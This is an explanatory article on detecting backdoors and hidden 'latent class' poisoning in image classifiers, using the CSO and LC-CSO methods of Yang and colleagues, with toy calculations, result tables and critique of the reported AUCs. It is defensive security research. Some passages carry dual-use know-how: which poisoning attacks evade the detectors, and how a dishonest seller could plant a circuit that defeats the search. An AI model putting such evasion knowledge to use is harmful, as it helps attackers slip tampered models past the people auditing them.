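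Take a door camera with a backdoor. Ana's photographs are (1, 0, 0, 0), Ben's (0, 1, 0, 0) and Chloe's (0, 0, 1, 0), and the fourth number registers a pair of sunglasses that acts as the trigger. The poisoned example, Ana in the sunglasses with Ben's label, is b = (1, 0, 0, 2). Suppose training produces these weights:

- Ana: (4, 0, 0, 0)
- Ben: (1, 3, 0, 2), which is three times his own photograph plus b
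- Chloe: (0, 0, 3, 0)

The attack works. An ordinary photograph of Ana scores 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Adding the sunglasses raises the score for Ben to 5 and leaves the score for Ana at 4.

A simple detector could find the highest score each class can reach with an input y of length 1. A class reaches its highest score when y points in the same direction as its weight vector, and that score equals the vector's length. This gives 4 for Ana, √14 or about 3.74 for Ben, and 3 for Chloe. Ana has the highest score, so the detector would not pick out Ben.

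CSO adds the condition that y must be at right angles to all the examples of the class being tested. For Ana, the first entry of y must be 0, and since her other weights are 0, her best score falls from 4 to 0. Chloe's falls to 0 for the same reason. For Ben, the condition removes the second entry, but the weights (1, 0, 0, 2) remain. His best score is their length, √5 or about 2.24, which makes him the clear outlier.

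Real classifiers don't fully satisfy the assumptions. Yang and colleagues say the weights have the required form in the multi-class perceptron, a simple training method. But the usual version also subtracts an example from the weights of any class it is wrongly assigned to. If training had subtracted one of Ana's photographs from Chloe's weights, those weights would be (−1, 0, 3, 0), and Chloe's best score under the condition would be 1 instead of 0. A class with many varied examples could also span the whole space, leaving no direction at right angles to all of them. The argument is therefore a reason to try the method on neural networks, but it doesn't prove that the method works there.

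The argument also applies to poisoning without a trigger, as long as the poisoned example lies outside the span of the features of Ben's own examples. Suppose the network represents the outsider as (0, 0, 0, 2), and his photograph adds that vector to Ben's weights. A score of 2 remains after the orthogonality condition removes Ben's features. If the network represents both men with the same features, no score remains and Ben's class appears unpoisoned.

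### The class mask and the penalty

A deep network computes its features from the image, and not all of them help to identify the class. For each class k, Yang and colleagues therefore learn a mask v_k, which gives every entry of the feature vector a number from 0 to 1. This mask applies to features inside the network, unlike the one in Neural Cleanse, which applies to pixels. They choose v_k to minimise

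Σ [ L(S_b(S_a(x) ⊙ v_k), k) − L(S_b(S_a(x) ⊙ (1 − v_k)), k) ],

summed over a few clean images x of class k. L is the loss. The first term is low if the head can recognise the class from the features that the mask keeps. The second is subtracted, so the total is lower if the head fails to recognise the class from the features that the mask leaves out.

Suppose one of Ben's photographs has the feature vector (3, 10, 0) because he looks slightly like Ana, and the head uses these three numbers directly as the scores for Ana, Ben and Chloe. The mask (0, 1, 0) keeps (0, 10, 0), which the head classifies as Ben with almost no loss. It leaves out (3, 0, 0), which the head classifies as Ana, with a loss of about 3.1 for the label "Ben". The objective is therefore about −3.1. A mask that kept everything would leave out (0, 0, 0), which has a loss of only about 1.1, so the objective would be about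 −1.1. Minimising the objective favours the mask that isolates Ben's own feature. But the formula doesn't penalise large masks, so the mask might also keep features that don't affect the result.

The next step replaces the strict right-angle condition with a penalty. If z is the input that the detector is adjusting, and t is the class it is testing, the penalty is

C_t(z) = average of max(0, cos(S_a(z), v_t ⊙ S_a(x)))

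over the clean images x of class t. It measures how closely the features of z resemble the intrinsic features of the class. If Ben's masked vector is (0, 10, 0, 0), an input with features (0, 3, 0, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.6. An input with features (0, 0, 0, 5) has no penalty.

The maximum with zero, which Yang and colleagues write as ReLU, affects vectors that point away from Ben's. For (0, −3, 0, 4), the cosine similarity is −0.6, but the penalty is 0. Without this step, the search could lower its objective by moving as far as possible in the opposite direction from Ben's features, which wouldn't necessarily bring it closer to the trigger.

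For MM-BD, the program now minimises

−margin + λC_t(z),

with λ set to 400. An input whose average similarity to Ben's features is 0.1 higher is then worthwhile only if its margin is at least 40 points larger. For Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, Yang and colleagues add the penalty for the altered images to the original objective. The detectors still compare the same quantities between classes, which are the margin, the size of the mask and the size of the added change. MM-BD originally needed no clean images, but with CSO it needs a few from each class.

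### Results on backdoors

Yang and colleagues trained ten networks for each attack and ten clean networks for each dataset. They ran every detector five times on each network with different random starting points, giving 50 trials for each set of ten networks. For an attacked network, a detection counted only if the detector also identified the right target. The trials aren't independent because each network was tested five times, so a single network could account for a difference of 10 percentage points.

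They deliberately used about the lowest poisoning rate at which an attack still succeeded around 90% of the time. BadNets, a standard backdoor attack whose trigger is a fixed patch of three by three pixels, needed only 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.1%. Here the attack was one-to-one, meant to make the model classify images from one source class as one target class.

In practice, the trigger also caused the network to misclassify 54% of the images from the other classes as the target class. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a mixed-label version, ML-BadNets, which adds the trigger to another 50 images from those classes but leaves their labels correct. This teaches the network to ignore the trigger outside the source class, and it reduced the unintended misclassification rate to 25%.

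The table shows the share of trials in which each detector gave the right result for one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, before and after adding CSO. For clean networks, the right result is no alarm. The attacked networks were ResNet-18s, except for the last three attacks, which used a close variant called PreActResNet-18. PT-RED used 100 clean images per class, and the other two detectors used ten with CSO.

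| Attack and poisoning rate | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean networks) | 86% → 96% | 72% → 70% | 62% → 72% |
| BadNets, 0.1% | 66% → 96% | 94% → 90% | 10% → 12% |
| ML-BadNets, 0.1% with false labels | 40% → 70% | 48% → 66% | 12% → 16% |
| Faint chessboard, 0.2% | 32% → 78% | 70% → 82% | 100% → 100% |
| One altered pixel, 3% | 68% → 100% | 78% → 96% | 100% → 100% |
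| WaNet, 5% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 14% | 10% → 10% |
| Input-aware trigger, 3% | 10% → 48% | 28% → 56% | 40% → 60% |
| Bpp, 1% | 0% → 36% | 0% → 8% | 0% → 12% |

CSO helped MM-BD the most. MM-BD's detection rate on BadNets attacks rose from 66% to 96%, and its false alarm rate on clean networks fell from 14% to 4%. The gains for Neural Cleanse and PT-RED were less consistent. PT-RED, which looks for faint additions, still missed most of the BadNets patches, so CSO doesn't fix a detector that searches for the wrong kind of trigger.

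Even with CSO, MM-BD missed 80% of the WaNet attacks, which warp the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. It also missed more than half of the attacks with an input-aware trigger, which differs from image to image, and most of the Bpp attacks, which reduce the number of colour levels in the image. ML-BadNets became harder to detect when Yang and colleagues added the trigger to a larger number of correctly labelled images. When these made up 0.3% of the training set, the detection rate fell from 70% to 46%.

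The low detection rates for WaNet depend on the type of attack. When the trigger made the model assign images from all other classes to the target class, MM-BD detected 90% of the WaNet attacks, or 88% with CSO. Detection also improves with more poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, MM-BD with CSO detected between 88% and 100% of four kinds of attack, including Bpp, when the trigger worked on every class. The latent class experiments used a similar rate, 11.1%, but this alone doesn't make their attacks easy to detect, because a latent class has no repeated trigger.

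Detection rates also vary with the type of network. In a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and learns how they relate, CSO raised MM-BD's detection rate from 42% to 78% for BadNets, but only from 0% to 20% for ML-BadNets. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, the rate rose from 68% to 92% for BadNets and from 0% to 36% for ML-BadNets.

### Clean images and design choices

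The defender needs only a small reference set. With five clean images per class, MM-BD with CSO detected 96% of BadNets attacks and wrongly flagged 8% of clean networks. With one image per class, it still detected 84% of the attacks but raised false alarms in 30% of trials on clean networks. Increasing the set from ten images to 100 made little difference to detection. When Yang and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the reference images, detection of BadNets fell only from 96% to 90%.

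Other tests support the method's more unusual parts. Using one mask for all classes lowered detection of BadNets from 96% to 88% and of ML-BadNets from 70% to 36%. Leaving out ReLU lowered the two rates to 70% and 32%. The penalty also worked better on features from later layers. Using features from the ninth convolutional layer instead of the last one lowered the rates to 74% and 56%.

### How far trigger and class features overlap

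CSO relies on the trigger's features being fairly different from those of the target class. Yang and colleagues measured this with the same masked and rectified cosine similarity that they use for the penalty. The table gives results from the last convolutional layer for five of their attacks, and all three columns are similarities to the target's intrinsic features.

| Attack | Source images without the trigger | Source images with the trigger | Genuine target images |
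|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Label-consistent | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Input-aware trigger | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Bpp | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Images with the trigger are less similar to the target class than its genuine members are, as the method requires, but they are far from orthogonal to it. The Bpp trigger moves source images most of the way to the target's features, which may explain why this attack is hard to detect. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because in attacks on every class, MM-BD with CSO detected 84% of the input-aware triggers, which have a high overlap, and only 76% of the label-consistent attacks, which poison correctly labelled images and have the lowest overlap of the five attacks.

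The first column is more relevant to latent classes because it shows that ordinary images of different known classes share features. Yang and colleagues note that dogs, cats, horses and frogs all have eyes and legs. A latent class of cats would probably share many features with several known classes, so penalizing those features would also suppress part of what the search is meant to find.

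## How LC-CSO searches a trained model for a latent class

LC-CSO searches for an input whose features don't resemble those of any known class but which the network still labels with high confidence. Yang and colleagues expect a clean network to have no such input, because it learned to recognise only the known classes. An attacked network may have one if it recognises the latent class by features that the known classes lack.

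The defender needs access to the network's internal features as well as its outputs. The defender also needs 30 clean images of each known class, which comes to 90 photographs for the door camera.

### Measuring resemblance to the known classes

The program first learns a mask v_k for each known class k, as in the backdoor version of CSO. It applies the mask to the feature vectors of the class's 30 images and averages the results. This average is the class's centroid:

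μ_k = average of v_k ⊙ S_a(x) over the clean images x of class k.

If the masked vectors for two photographs of Ben are (0, 9, 1) and (0, 11, 1), their centroid is (0, 10, 1).

The penalty for an input z is its average similarity to the K centroids, with negative similarities counted as zero:

C(z) = (1/K) Σ max(0, cos(S_a(z), μ_k)),

where the sum runs over all known classes. C is 0 if the features of z are at right angles to every centroid or point away from them, and it can't be more than 1.

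How to interpret a low C depends on what ordinary images score. Suppose there are nine known classes whose centroids are at right angles to each other. An image that matches Ben's centroid perfectly then has a similarity of 1 to Ben and 0 to the other eight, so C is only 1/9, or 0.11. With 1,000 employees it would be 0.001, so a perfect match would score barely higher than no match.

Real classes share features, so ordinary images score higher. In the networks with a BadNets backdoor, Yang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.56 between images of the target class and 0.39 between images of the source and target classes. If 0.39 were typical of the eight other classes, an ordinary image would have a C of about (0.56 + 8 × 0.39)/9, or 0.41, and those eight classes would account for 85% of it. To reach a low C, the search therefore has to avoid general features, such as eyes and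 legs, as well as the features that distinguish one class.

The backdoor version of CSO compares the input with each clean image separately, then averages the similarities. This can give a different result from comparing the input with the centroid when the images of a class vary. If two of Ben's masked vectors are (10, 3) and (10, −3), their centroid is (10, 0). An input with features (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.29 to the first vector and −0.29 to the second. Counting the negative similarity as zero gives an average of 0.14, but the similarity to the centroid is 0. With the centroid, the search can therefore use a feature that varies among Ben's photographs but averages to zero, without being penalised for it. Yang and colleagues found that centroids worked better, and suggest that comparing individual images may penalise too much.

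### Why the search avoids all known classes

The backdoor version of CSO tests one class at a time and penalises only that class's features. When it tests Ben's class, also penalising Ana's features could remove part of the evidence, because a poisoned photograph may show Ana wearing the trigger.

LC-CSO runs one kind of search for the whole network and accepts a confident answer for any class. A confident answer is therefore suspicious only if the search avoids the features of every known class. If it penalised only Ben's features, an ordinary photograph of Ana would pass, because the network is confident about it and it doesn't look like Ben.

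This also means the number of searches doesn't grow with the number of classes. LC-CSO runs 64 searches per network, while MM-BD runs 30 for each class, or 270 for nine classes. But the search also loses any features the outsider shares with Ana or Chloe.

### The search and the decision

LC-CSO measures confidence with entropy, which is low when one class has almost all of the probability and high when the classes share it evenly. With p_k(z) standing for the softmax probability of class k,

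H(z) = −Σ p_k(z) ln p_k(z).

In the earlier example with shares of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, the entropy is about 0.52. Three equal shares would give ln 3, or about 1.10, and complete certainty would give 0.

The program then adjusts the input to minimise

C(z) + βH(z),

where β sets the weight of the entropy. Yang and colleagues use β = 0.0005.

The result of the search depends on its starting point. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), which uses a similar search to study individual units of a network, explains that such problems are generally non-convex, so small steps lead only to a local optimum. LC-CSO therefore starts from 64 random inputs. For each final input, it records the penalty C, the highest softmax probability, and the class with that probability.

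The next step discards every result whose highest probability is below a confidence threshold, τ_conf. Among the results that remain, the program finds the lowest penalty, q, and applies the rule

report an attack if q < τ_cso,

where τ_cso is a second threshold. The class that the network assigns to this one input is the suspected target. If no result is confident enough, q is infinite and the program reports no attack.

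Here are four invented results for the door camera, with thresholds of 0.9 for confidence and 0.2 for C:

| Search | C | Highest probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.41 | Ana |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.97 | Ben |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.99 | Chloe |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.99 | Ana |

The first search has the lowest C, but the program discards it because the network classifies its input with low confidence. Of the other three searches, the second has the lowest C, at 0.06. This is below 0.2, so the program reports an attack with Ben as the target.

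Yang and colleagues don't state the value of either threshold. To set τ_cso, a defender could train clean networks of the same type and see how low q gets, although this takes much more data than 30 images per class. The defender couldn't reuse a threshold from another task unchanged, because C depends on the number of classes and how similar they are.

They also say that inputs with low similarity to the known classes should lead "consistently" to the target class, but the decision uses a single input. Ten searches that all gave a low C with high confidence and pointed to Ben would be more convincing than one that pointed to Ben and nine that disagreed, but the rule treats the two cases the same.

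### A case small enough to calculate

Suppose a network has three features and two known classes, whose centroids are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). In the attacked network, the head's weights are w₁ = (4, 0, 4) for class 1 and w₂ = (0, 4, 0) for class 2. The third number in w₁ comes from the latent class, which the attacker labelled as class 1. In a clean network, w₁ is (4, 0, 0) and w₂ is the same.

| Network | Feature vector | Logits | Probability of class 1 | C |
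|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | (0, 0, 1) | 4 and 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Clean | (0, 0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Clean | (1, 0, 0) | 4 and 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |

The feature vector (0, 0, 1) is at right angles to both centroids, so its penalty is 0 in either network. The attacked network assigns it to class 1 with a probability of 0.98, while the clean network gives both classes equal probability. For the clean network to reach 0.98, the vector must include some of the first feature. The vector (1, 0, 0) includes enough, but it matches the centroid of class 1, so its penalty C is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5.

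In this example, a low C with high confidence reveals the attack, but the same combination can occur in a clean network. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a feature vector, while the logits depend on it. The vector (1, 0, 10) gives the clean network logits of 4 and 0, and therefore the same probability of 0.98, but its similarity to the first centroid is only about 0.10, so C is about 0.05. The large third number makes C low, and the first number makes the network confident.

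An optimised image might produce such a vector even if no photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) report in *Don't trust your eyes* that images designed to activate a unit of a network usually do so much more strongly than natural images. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an extreme example from a model that predicts brain activity. For a face-sensitive region, the model predicted a response about four times as strong to an optimised image as to a photograph of a face.

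A clean network can also become confident by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose it has learned that the third feature counts against class 2, so that w₂ is (0, 4, −4). The vector (0, 0, 1) then has logits of 0 and −4, which again give class 1 a probability of 0.98 with C at 0, even though the vector contains only evidence against class 2 and none for class 1. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, warn that making the alternatives unlikely is often the easiest way to raise a class's softmax probability. They got better-looking images by increasing the logit of the class itself. LC-CSO uses softmax probabilities for both the entropy and the confidence threshold, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of confidence. With nine classes, an input has to rule out eight alternatives instead of one, which should be harder.

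### What the small weight on entropy means

The entropy term has very little influence on the search. With nine classes, entropy is at most ln 9, or about 2.2, and multiplying this by 0.0005 gives 0.0011. Reducing the similarity to just one of the nine centroids by 0.01 lowers C by the same amount, which is enough to offset a complete loss of the network's confidence.

In the clean toy network, the objective is about 0.50005 at (1, 0, 0), where the network is confident, and 0.00035 at (0, 0, 1), where it is undecided. A search that can move freely between the two points will end at (0, 0, 1), and the confidence threshold will discard the result. In the attacked network, the search also moves towards (0, 0, 1), but the network is still confident there.

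So the search mostly looks for unfamiliar features, and the threshold then tests whether the network is confident about them. This may be an advantage, because if β were 1, the objective in the clean network would be about 0.59 at (1, 0, 0) and 0.69 at (0, 0, 1), so the program would choose the confident input. That input would pass the first threshold, and only its C could show that the network was clean.

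The entropy could still matter when every similarity is zero or negative. C is then at its minimum of 0, and small changes to the input may leave it there, so only the entropy determines the direction of the search. Its effect is probably small, though, because the detector worked almost as well in the researchers' tests with β set to 0.

Restarts have to compensate for this lack of guidance. Real feature vectors have hundreds of entries or more, and nine centroids rule out only a few directions. Many of the remaining directions may differ from all nine centroids without producing a confident prediction. The starting point largely determines whether a search ends in the direction of the latent class.

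If each search had a 5% chance of finding the latent class, independently of the others, at least one of the 64 would find it 96% of the time. With a 1% chance, this falls to 47%. Similarly, if 1% of searches in a clean network ended in a misleading input like (1, 0, 10), with low C and high confidence, the program would wrongly report 47% of clean networks. More restarts make both correct detections and false reports more likely, because a single input decides the result.

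### Turning the result into a picture

The defender can look at the image that gives the lowest C, but it usually looks like noise if the program adjusts each pixel separately. Olah and colleagues explain that the network responds strongly to fine patterns that don't occur in real photographs. They don't fully understand the cause, but think an important part is the way many networks shrink the image from layer to layer, which creates checkerboard patterns in the signal that guides the search. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar noise from searches that optimise only cosine similarity, the measure C is based on.

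To get clearer pictures, Yang and colleagues describe the image as a sum of waves. Slow waves produce broad areas of light and colour, while fast ones produce edges and fine detail. The program searches for a spectrum s, which gives the strength and position of each wave, and converts it into an image with the inverse Fourier transform:

z = σ(FFT⁻¹(s ⊙ κ)).

The function σ keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The decay factor κ gives more weight to slow waves. For a wave with horizontal and vertical frequencies f_u and f_v, it is

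κ = 1 / max(√(f_u² + f_v²), 1/N)^α,

where N is the height or width of the image, whichever is larger. The 1/N prevents a division by zero for the part of the image that doesn't vary at all. A larger α favours slow waves more strongly.

Images in CIFAR-10 are 32 pixels wide. A wave that crosses the image once has a frequency of 1/32, and one that alternates from pixel to pixel has 1/2. With α = 1, their decay factors are 32 and 2, so an equal change in the spectrum alters the slow wave 16 times as much, and broad shapes appear long before fine noise. If the program uses plain gradient descent, κ also scales each step in the spectrum, and the slow wave changes 16², or 256, times as fast for the same slope.

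The decay factor makes fine noise form more slowly but doesn't prevent it, because the spectrum can grow to compensate. As Olah and colleagues explain, describing the image this way leaves the minima of the objective where they were but can change which one the search reaches. The picture may therefore show a different solution from the one a search over pixels would find.

Noise can also persist in images made with the Fourier method. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) found that these images still have much more fine detail than natural ones. It suggests that favouring low-frequency waves stops working in very deep networks, and instead fixes the strength of each wave at a level typical of natural images, so the search can change only the wave's position. A ResNet-18 is fairly shallow, so this may be less of a problem for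 LC-CSO.

### The pictures from CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues show one picture for each of the 90 pairs of latent and target classes in CIFAR-10. They report that the pictures contain recognisable features of the latent class, whichever class was the target. When the latent class was airplane, many pictures contained crosses that resembled a body and wings. They also describe cat-like faces, the antlers and outlines of deer, green textures for frogs, and triangles like sails for ships. They don't describe the pictures for the other five latent classes, and they show none for Tiny-ImageNet.

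They stress that the pictures are not recovered training images but can provide interpretable evidence about the latent class. If the same cross appears for nine different targets, it is unlikely to come from the target class, which counts in favour of the method.

However, the researchers judged the pictures by eye and already knew which class each one was supposed to show. A cross in a row labelled "airplane" is easy to see as an airplane, but it could also be a bird with its wings spread. The decay factor favours simple shapes and smooth areas of colour, so some pictures might look like sails or green frogs by chance. Yang and colleagues don't give the value of α, which affects how smooth the pictures are.

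A better test would use the ten clean networks, from which the paper shows no pictures. The one trained without any airplanes has the same nine known classes as the networks in the airplane row. If its picture also contained a cross, the shape would come from avoiding those nine classes, not from poisoned data.

The researchers could also have checked whether the network's feature vectors for the pictures resemble those for the latent class. For an attack that used cats, they could have compared a picture's feature vector with the average for the 1,000 test images of cats and with the average for the target class. A high similarity to cats and a low similarity to the target would support their interpretation without relying on visual judgment. They don't report this comparison, and they don't give C or the confidence for any of the pictures.

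### Whether people can identify a hidden class

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who didn't know a backdoor's trigger could identify it from similar pictures. They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, used nine methods to produce pictures of the triggers, and asked 100 people per method to choose each trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

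Four of the backdoors resembled a latent class attack. The researchers relabelled photographs that already contained a certain object, without changing the images. For example, they labelled photographs with a fork in them as cicadas. None of the four objects was an ImageNet class, but the photographs came from known classes, so these were semantic backdoors. They were fairly weak, with success rates between 31% and 43%.

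The two methods that used Fourier images were among the worst, and Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that either worked. Even with the best of the nine methods, people found the right trigger less than half the time on average. Most of the better ones optimised patches to fool the network when placed on other images. *SNAFUE*, which Casper and colleagues introduced, instead searched a collection of natural images for patches with similar features.

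LC-CSO may do better than those Fourier methods because it penalises the features of every known class, whereas neither of them tried to remove the ordinary features of a cicada. One produced an image with the highest possible score for the target class, which would show a cicada as well as, or instead of, a fork. The other produced images for inner units that contribute to that score. The Fourier results are still a reason not to assume that strangers would recognise the airplanes and deer. A similar survey would be easy to run on the 90 pictures from CIFAR-10.

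Experiments on normal networks also give reason for caution about optimised images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites research by Zimmermann and colleagues in which such images gave people no better insight into a network than examples from the data did. But a defender looking for a latent class has no examples of it, so even a poor image might show him something he couldn't learn from his reference set.

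### How the network processes such pictures

A picture can look like a cat without affecting an image classifier the way a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For each class, they made an optimised image and compared the activity it caused in every layer with that caused by real photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and photographs of different classes scored 0.

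In the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0. An image optimised to look like a cat to the network was no more similar to cat photographs than photographs of flowers or pizza were. The similarity increased in the last third. LC-CSO reads its features near the end of the network, where the match should be better. However, Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activity in late layers doesn't prove that the network produced it in the same way.

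Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Suppose you know which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. If you guess that any other input gives a value halfway between them, you will be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method based on this information can guarantee a smaller error.

This limit affects the interpretation of the pictures more than the detection rule. LC-CSO reports an attack when it finds an input with low C and high confidence, and anyone with the network and the reference set can check both numbers. To conclude that the network assigns real airplanes to the target class, the defender has to assume that the network will treat photographs as it treats the picture, which neither number establishes.

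### A seller who tampers with the search

An attacker who controls the network itself could interfere with this kind of search. In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguished natural photographs from optimised images with 99.49% accuracy. The network still responded normally to photographs, and its own accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. But a search for what activated a unit could produce an unrelated picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

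A second experiment, on a ResNet-50, added units that stayed inactive for natural photographs but responded to the unusually strong activity that optimised images cause. This removed the need to recognise optimised images separately. The pictures for all 512 units in a layer became nearly identical, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

The dishonest seller in *Neural Trojans* could build such a circuit, but someone who can only add mislabelled photographs to the training data can't. The seller might even be able to defeat the detection rule. LC-CSO starts from random inputs, so if the network detected that these were artificial and gave every class the same score, no result would pass the confidence threshold and the program would report no attack. Nobody seems to have tried this against LC-CSO, but the first experiment suggests that it would be feasible.

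Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion about it. A defender who sees crosses in such an image could run 100 real photographs of airplanes through the network. If it labelled nearly all of them as frogs, which don't look like airplanes, this would be much stronger evidence of a latent class than the optimised image. The check would be less useful for a door camera, because a smooth image of a face might not be detailed enough to identify the outsider.

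## How well LC-CSO detects the attack

Yang and colleagues tested LC-CSO on the 90 attacked and ten clean models they had trained for each dataset. They knew of no other detector for latent class attacks, so they compared LC-CSO with Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, which search for backdoor triggers. The table gives the ROC AUC of each detector.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet (ten classes) |
|---|---|---|
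| LC-CSO | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| MM-BD | 0.58 | 0.60 |

LC-CSO did best on both datasets. If the reported figures are ordinary AUCs, it rated a randomly chosen attacked CIFAR-10 model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 89% of the time.

The comparison omits an obvious alternative, MM-BD with CSO. The same researchers had already shown that CSO makes MM-BD much better at finding backdoors, and their linear argument also applies to poisoned examples without a trigger, so MM-BD with CSO might have found many of the latent classes too. Without that result, it's unclear how much LC-CSO gains by suppressing the features of all known classes instead of one class at a time. SODA, the detector for semantic backdoors, is also missing.

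LC-CSO's lower score on Tiny-ImageNet could have several causes. The images, the network and the models' accuracy all differ from those for CIFAR-10, and the attacks were less successful, at 77.2% on average. If some attacks largely failed, those networks may have learned little about the latent class, but they still count as attacked in the AUC, so failing to detect them lowers the score.

### Credit only for the right target

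Yang and colleagues count a detection as correct only if the detector both flags the attacked model and names the right target class. They used the same rule for backdoors, where they reported the share of trials that a detector got right at a fixed threshold, so the rule's effect is clear. For latent classes, they report an AUC and don't explain how they applied the rule when computing it.

Radiologists have a similar problem, because they can correctly call a scan abnormal while pointing at healthy tissue. Lin and Gifford (2026), in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, describe a standard solution, the localization ROC curve, which counts a true positive only if the marked position is close enough to the real one. *A Flexible Three-Dimensional Hetero-phase Computed Tomography Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Detection Algorithm* (2021) uses this curve for liver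 cancer detection and evaluates each scan by its most suspicious spot, much as LC-CSO evaluates a network by a single input. The curve may never reach 100%, because lowering the threshold doesn't help when the most suspicious spot is in the wrong place.

Clarkson (2007) extended the curve to estimates of quantities other than location and showed how to calculate the area under it from pairs of cases. For latent classes, a pair of one attacked and one clean model would count toward the area only if the attacked model had the higher score and the detector correctly identified that model's target.

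In the earlier example of three attacked and two clean models, five of the six pairs were in the right order. One attacked model, with a score of 0.7, ranked above both clean ones. If the detector named the wrong target for that model, its two pairs would count as wrong, and the area would fall from 5/6 (0.83) to 3/6 (0.50) even though the scores hadn't changed.

Guessing also gives a much lower result under this rule. A detector with random scores puts the attacked model first in half of the pairs, and a random guess among nine known classes is right one time in nine. The expected area is therefore

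1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18, or about 0.06,

instead of the usual 0.5.

This changes the meaning of the 0.36 for Neural Cleanse on Tiny-ImageNet. As an ordinary AUC, it would mean that clean models usually looked more suspicious than attacked ones. With the rule built in, it would be about six times the score expected from guessing. There is some reason to expect a low ordinary AUC too, because Yang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse raised false alarms in 90% of trials on clean Tiny-ImageNet models, though with 40 classes instead of ten.

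The strict reading would also make LC-CSO's results more impressive, because the area can't be larger than the share of attacked models whose target the detector identifies correctly. An area of 0.89 would mean that LC-CSO identified the right target in at least about 80 of the 90 CIFAR-10 models, and 0.77 would mean at least about 69 of the 90 Tiny-ImageNet models. An ordinary AUC of 0.89 would not show how often LC-CSO identified the right class.

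But the strict reading also makes the trigger detectors look better. A score of 0.60 would mean that Neural Cleanse found the right target in at least about 54 of the 90 CIFAR-10 models, a decent result for a method that searches for small patches. The researchers conclude that detecting latent class attacks requires a different signal from the one trigger detectors use. The ordinary reading supports this conclusion better, because scores of 0.60 and 0.58 are then close to guessing. A list of the 100 scores for each dataset, with the suspected class beside each, would show which reading is correct.

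### How precise the scores are

Yang and colleagues give the AUCs without error bars. Kerekes (2008) criticised this practice in research on detecting targets in images, because it makes results look more accurate than a small sample can justify. The experiment used only ten clean models, so each false alarm moves the measured false alarm rate by 10 percentage points. That is too coarse to distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 8%.

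Each clean model also appears in 90 of the 900 pairs, so one clean model can change the AUC by up to 0.1. An ordinary AUC of 0.89 means that about 99 pairs are in the wrong order, and very different detectors could have that AUC. For example, if ten attacked models look less suspicious than every clean one and the other 80 look more suspicious, the detector can catch 80 attacks without a false alarm. If instead one clean model looks more suspicious than all 90 attacked ones, and one attacked model looks less suspicious than the other nine clean ones, the detector can't catch any attack without flagging that clean model, but it can catch 89 with that one false alarm.

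Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an ordinary AUC, which is roughly how far the result would typically vary from one sample of models to another. With θ for the AUC, n_a for the number of attacked models and n_c for the number of clean ones, it is

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (n_a − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n_c − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n_a × n_c) }.

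Q₁ is the chance that two random attacked models both score higher than one random clean model. Q₂ is the chance that one random attacked model scores higher than two random clean ones. Calculating them exactly requires the individual scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that they could estimate both from θ alone:

Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ).

These estimates assume a particular distribution of scores, but other plausible distributions gave similar standard errors. For LC-CSO on CIFAR-10, θ is 0.89, so θ² is 0.7921, Q₁ is 0.8018 and Q₂ is 0.8382. The three terms in the square brackets are then

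0.098 + 0.863 + 0.415 = 1.376.

Dividing by 900 gives 0.00153, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.039. For Tiny-ImageNet, the terms are 0.177, 2.947 and 0.693, which give a standard error of 0.065. Rough 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors to each side, are 0.81 to 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 to 0.90 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The 900 pairs reuse the same 100 models, so the AUC of 0.89 has the same standard error as it would if it came from 64 pairs with no model in common. Training 80 more clean models, to make 90 of each kind, would have reduced the standard errors to about 0.025 and 0.035.

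For a detector that only guesses, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.097, so its AUC would fall between 0.31 and 0.69 about 95% of the time. All four results for Neural Cleanse and MM-BD are in this range, including the 0.36. So on the ordinary reading, there is no good evidence that either detector does better or worse than guessing on latent class attacks.

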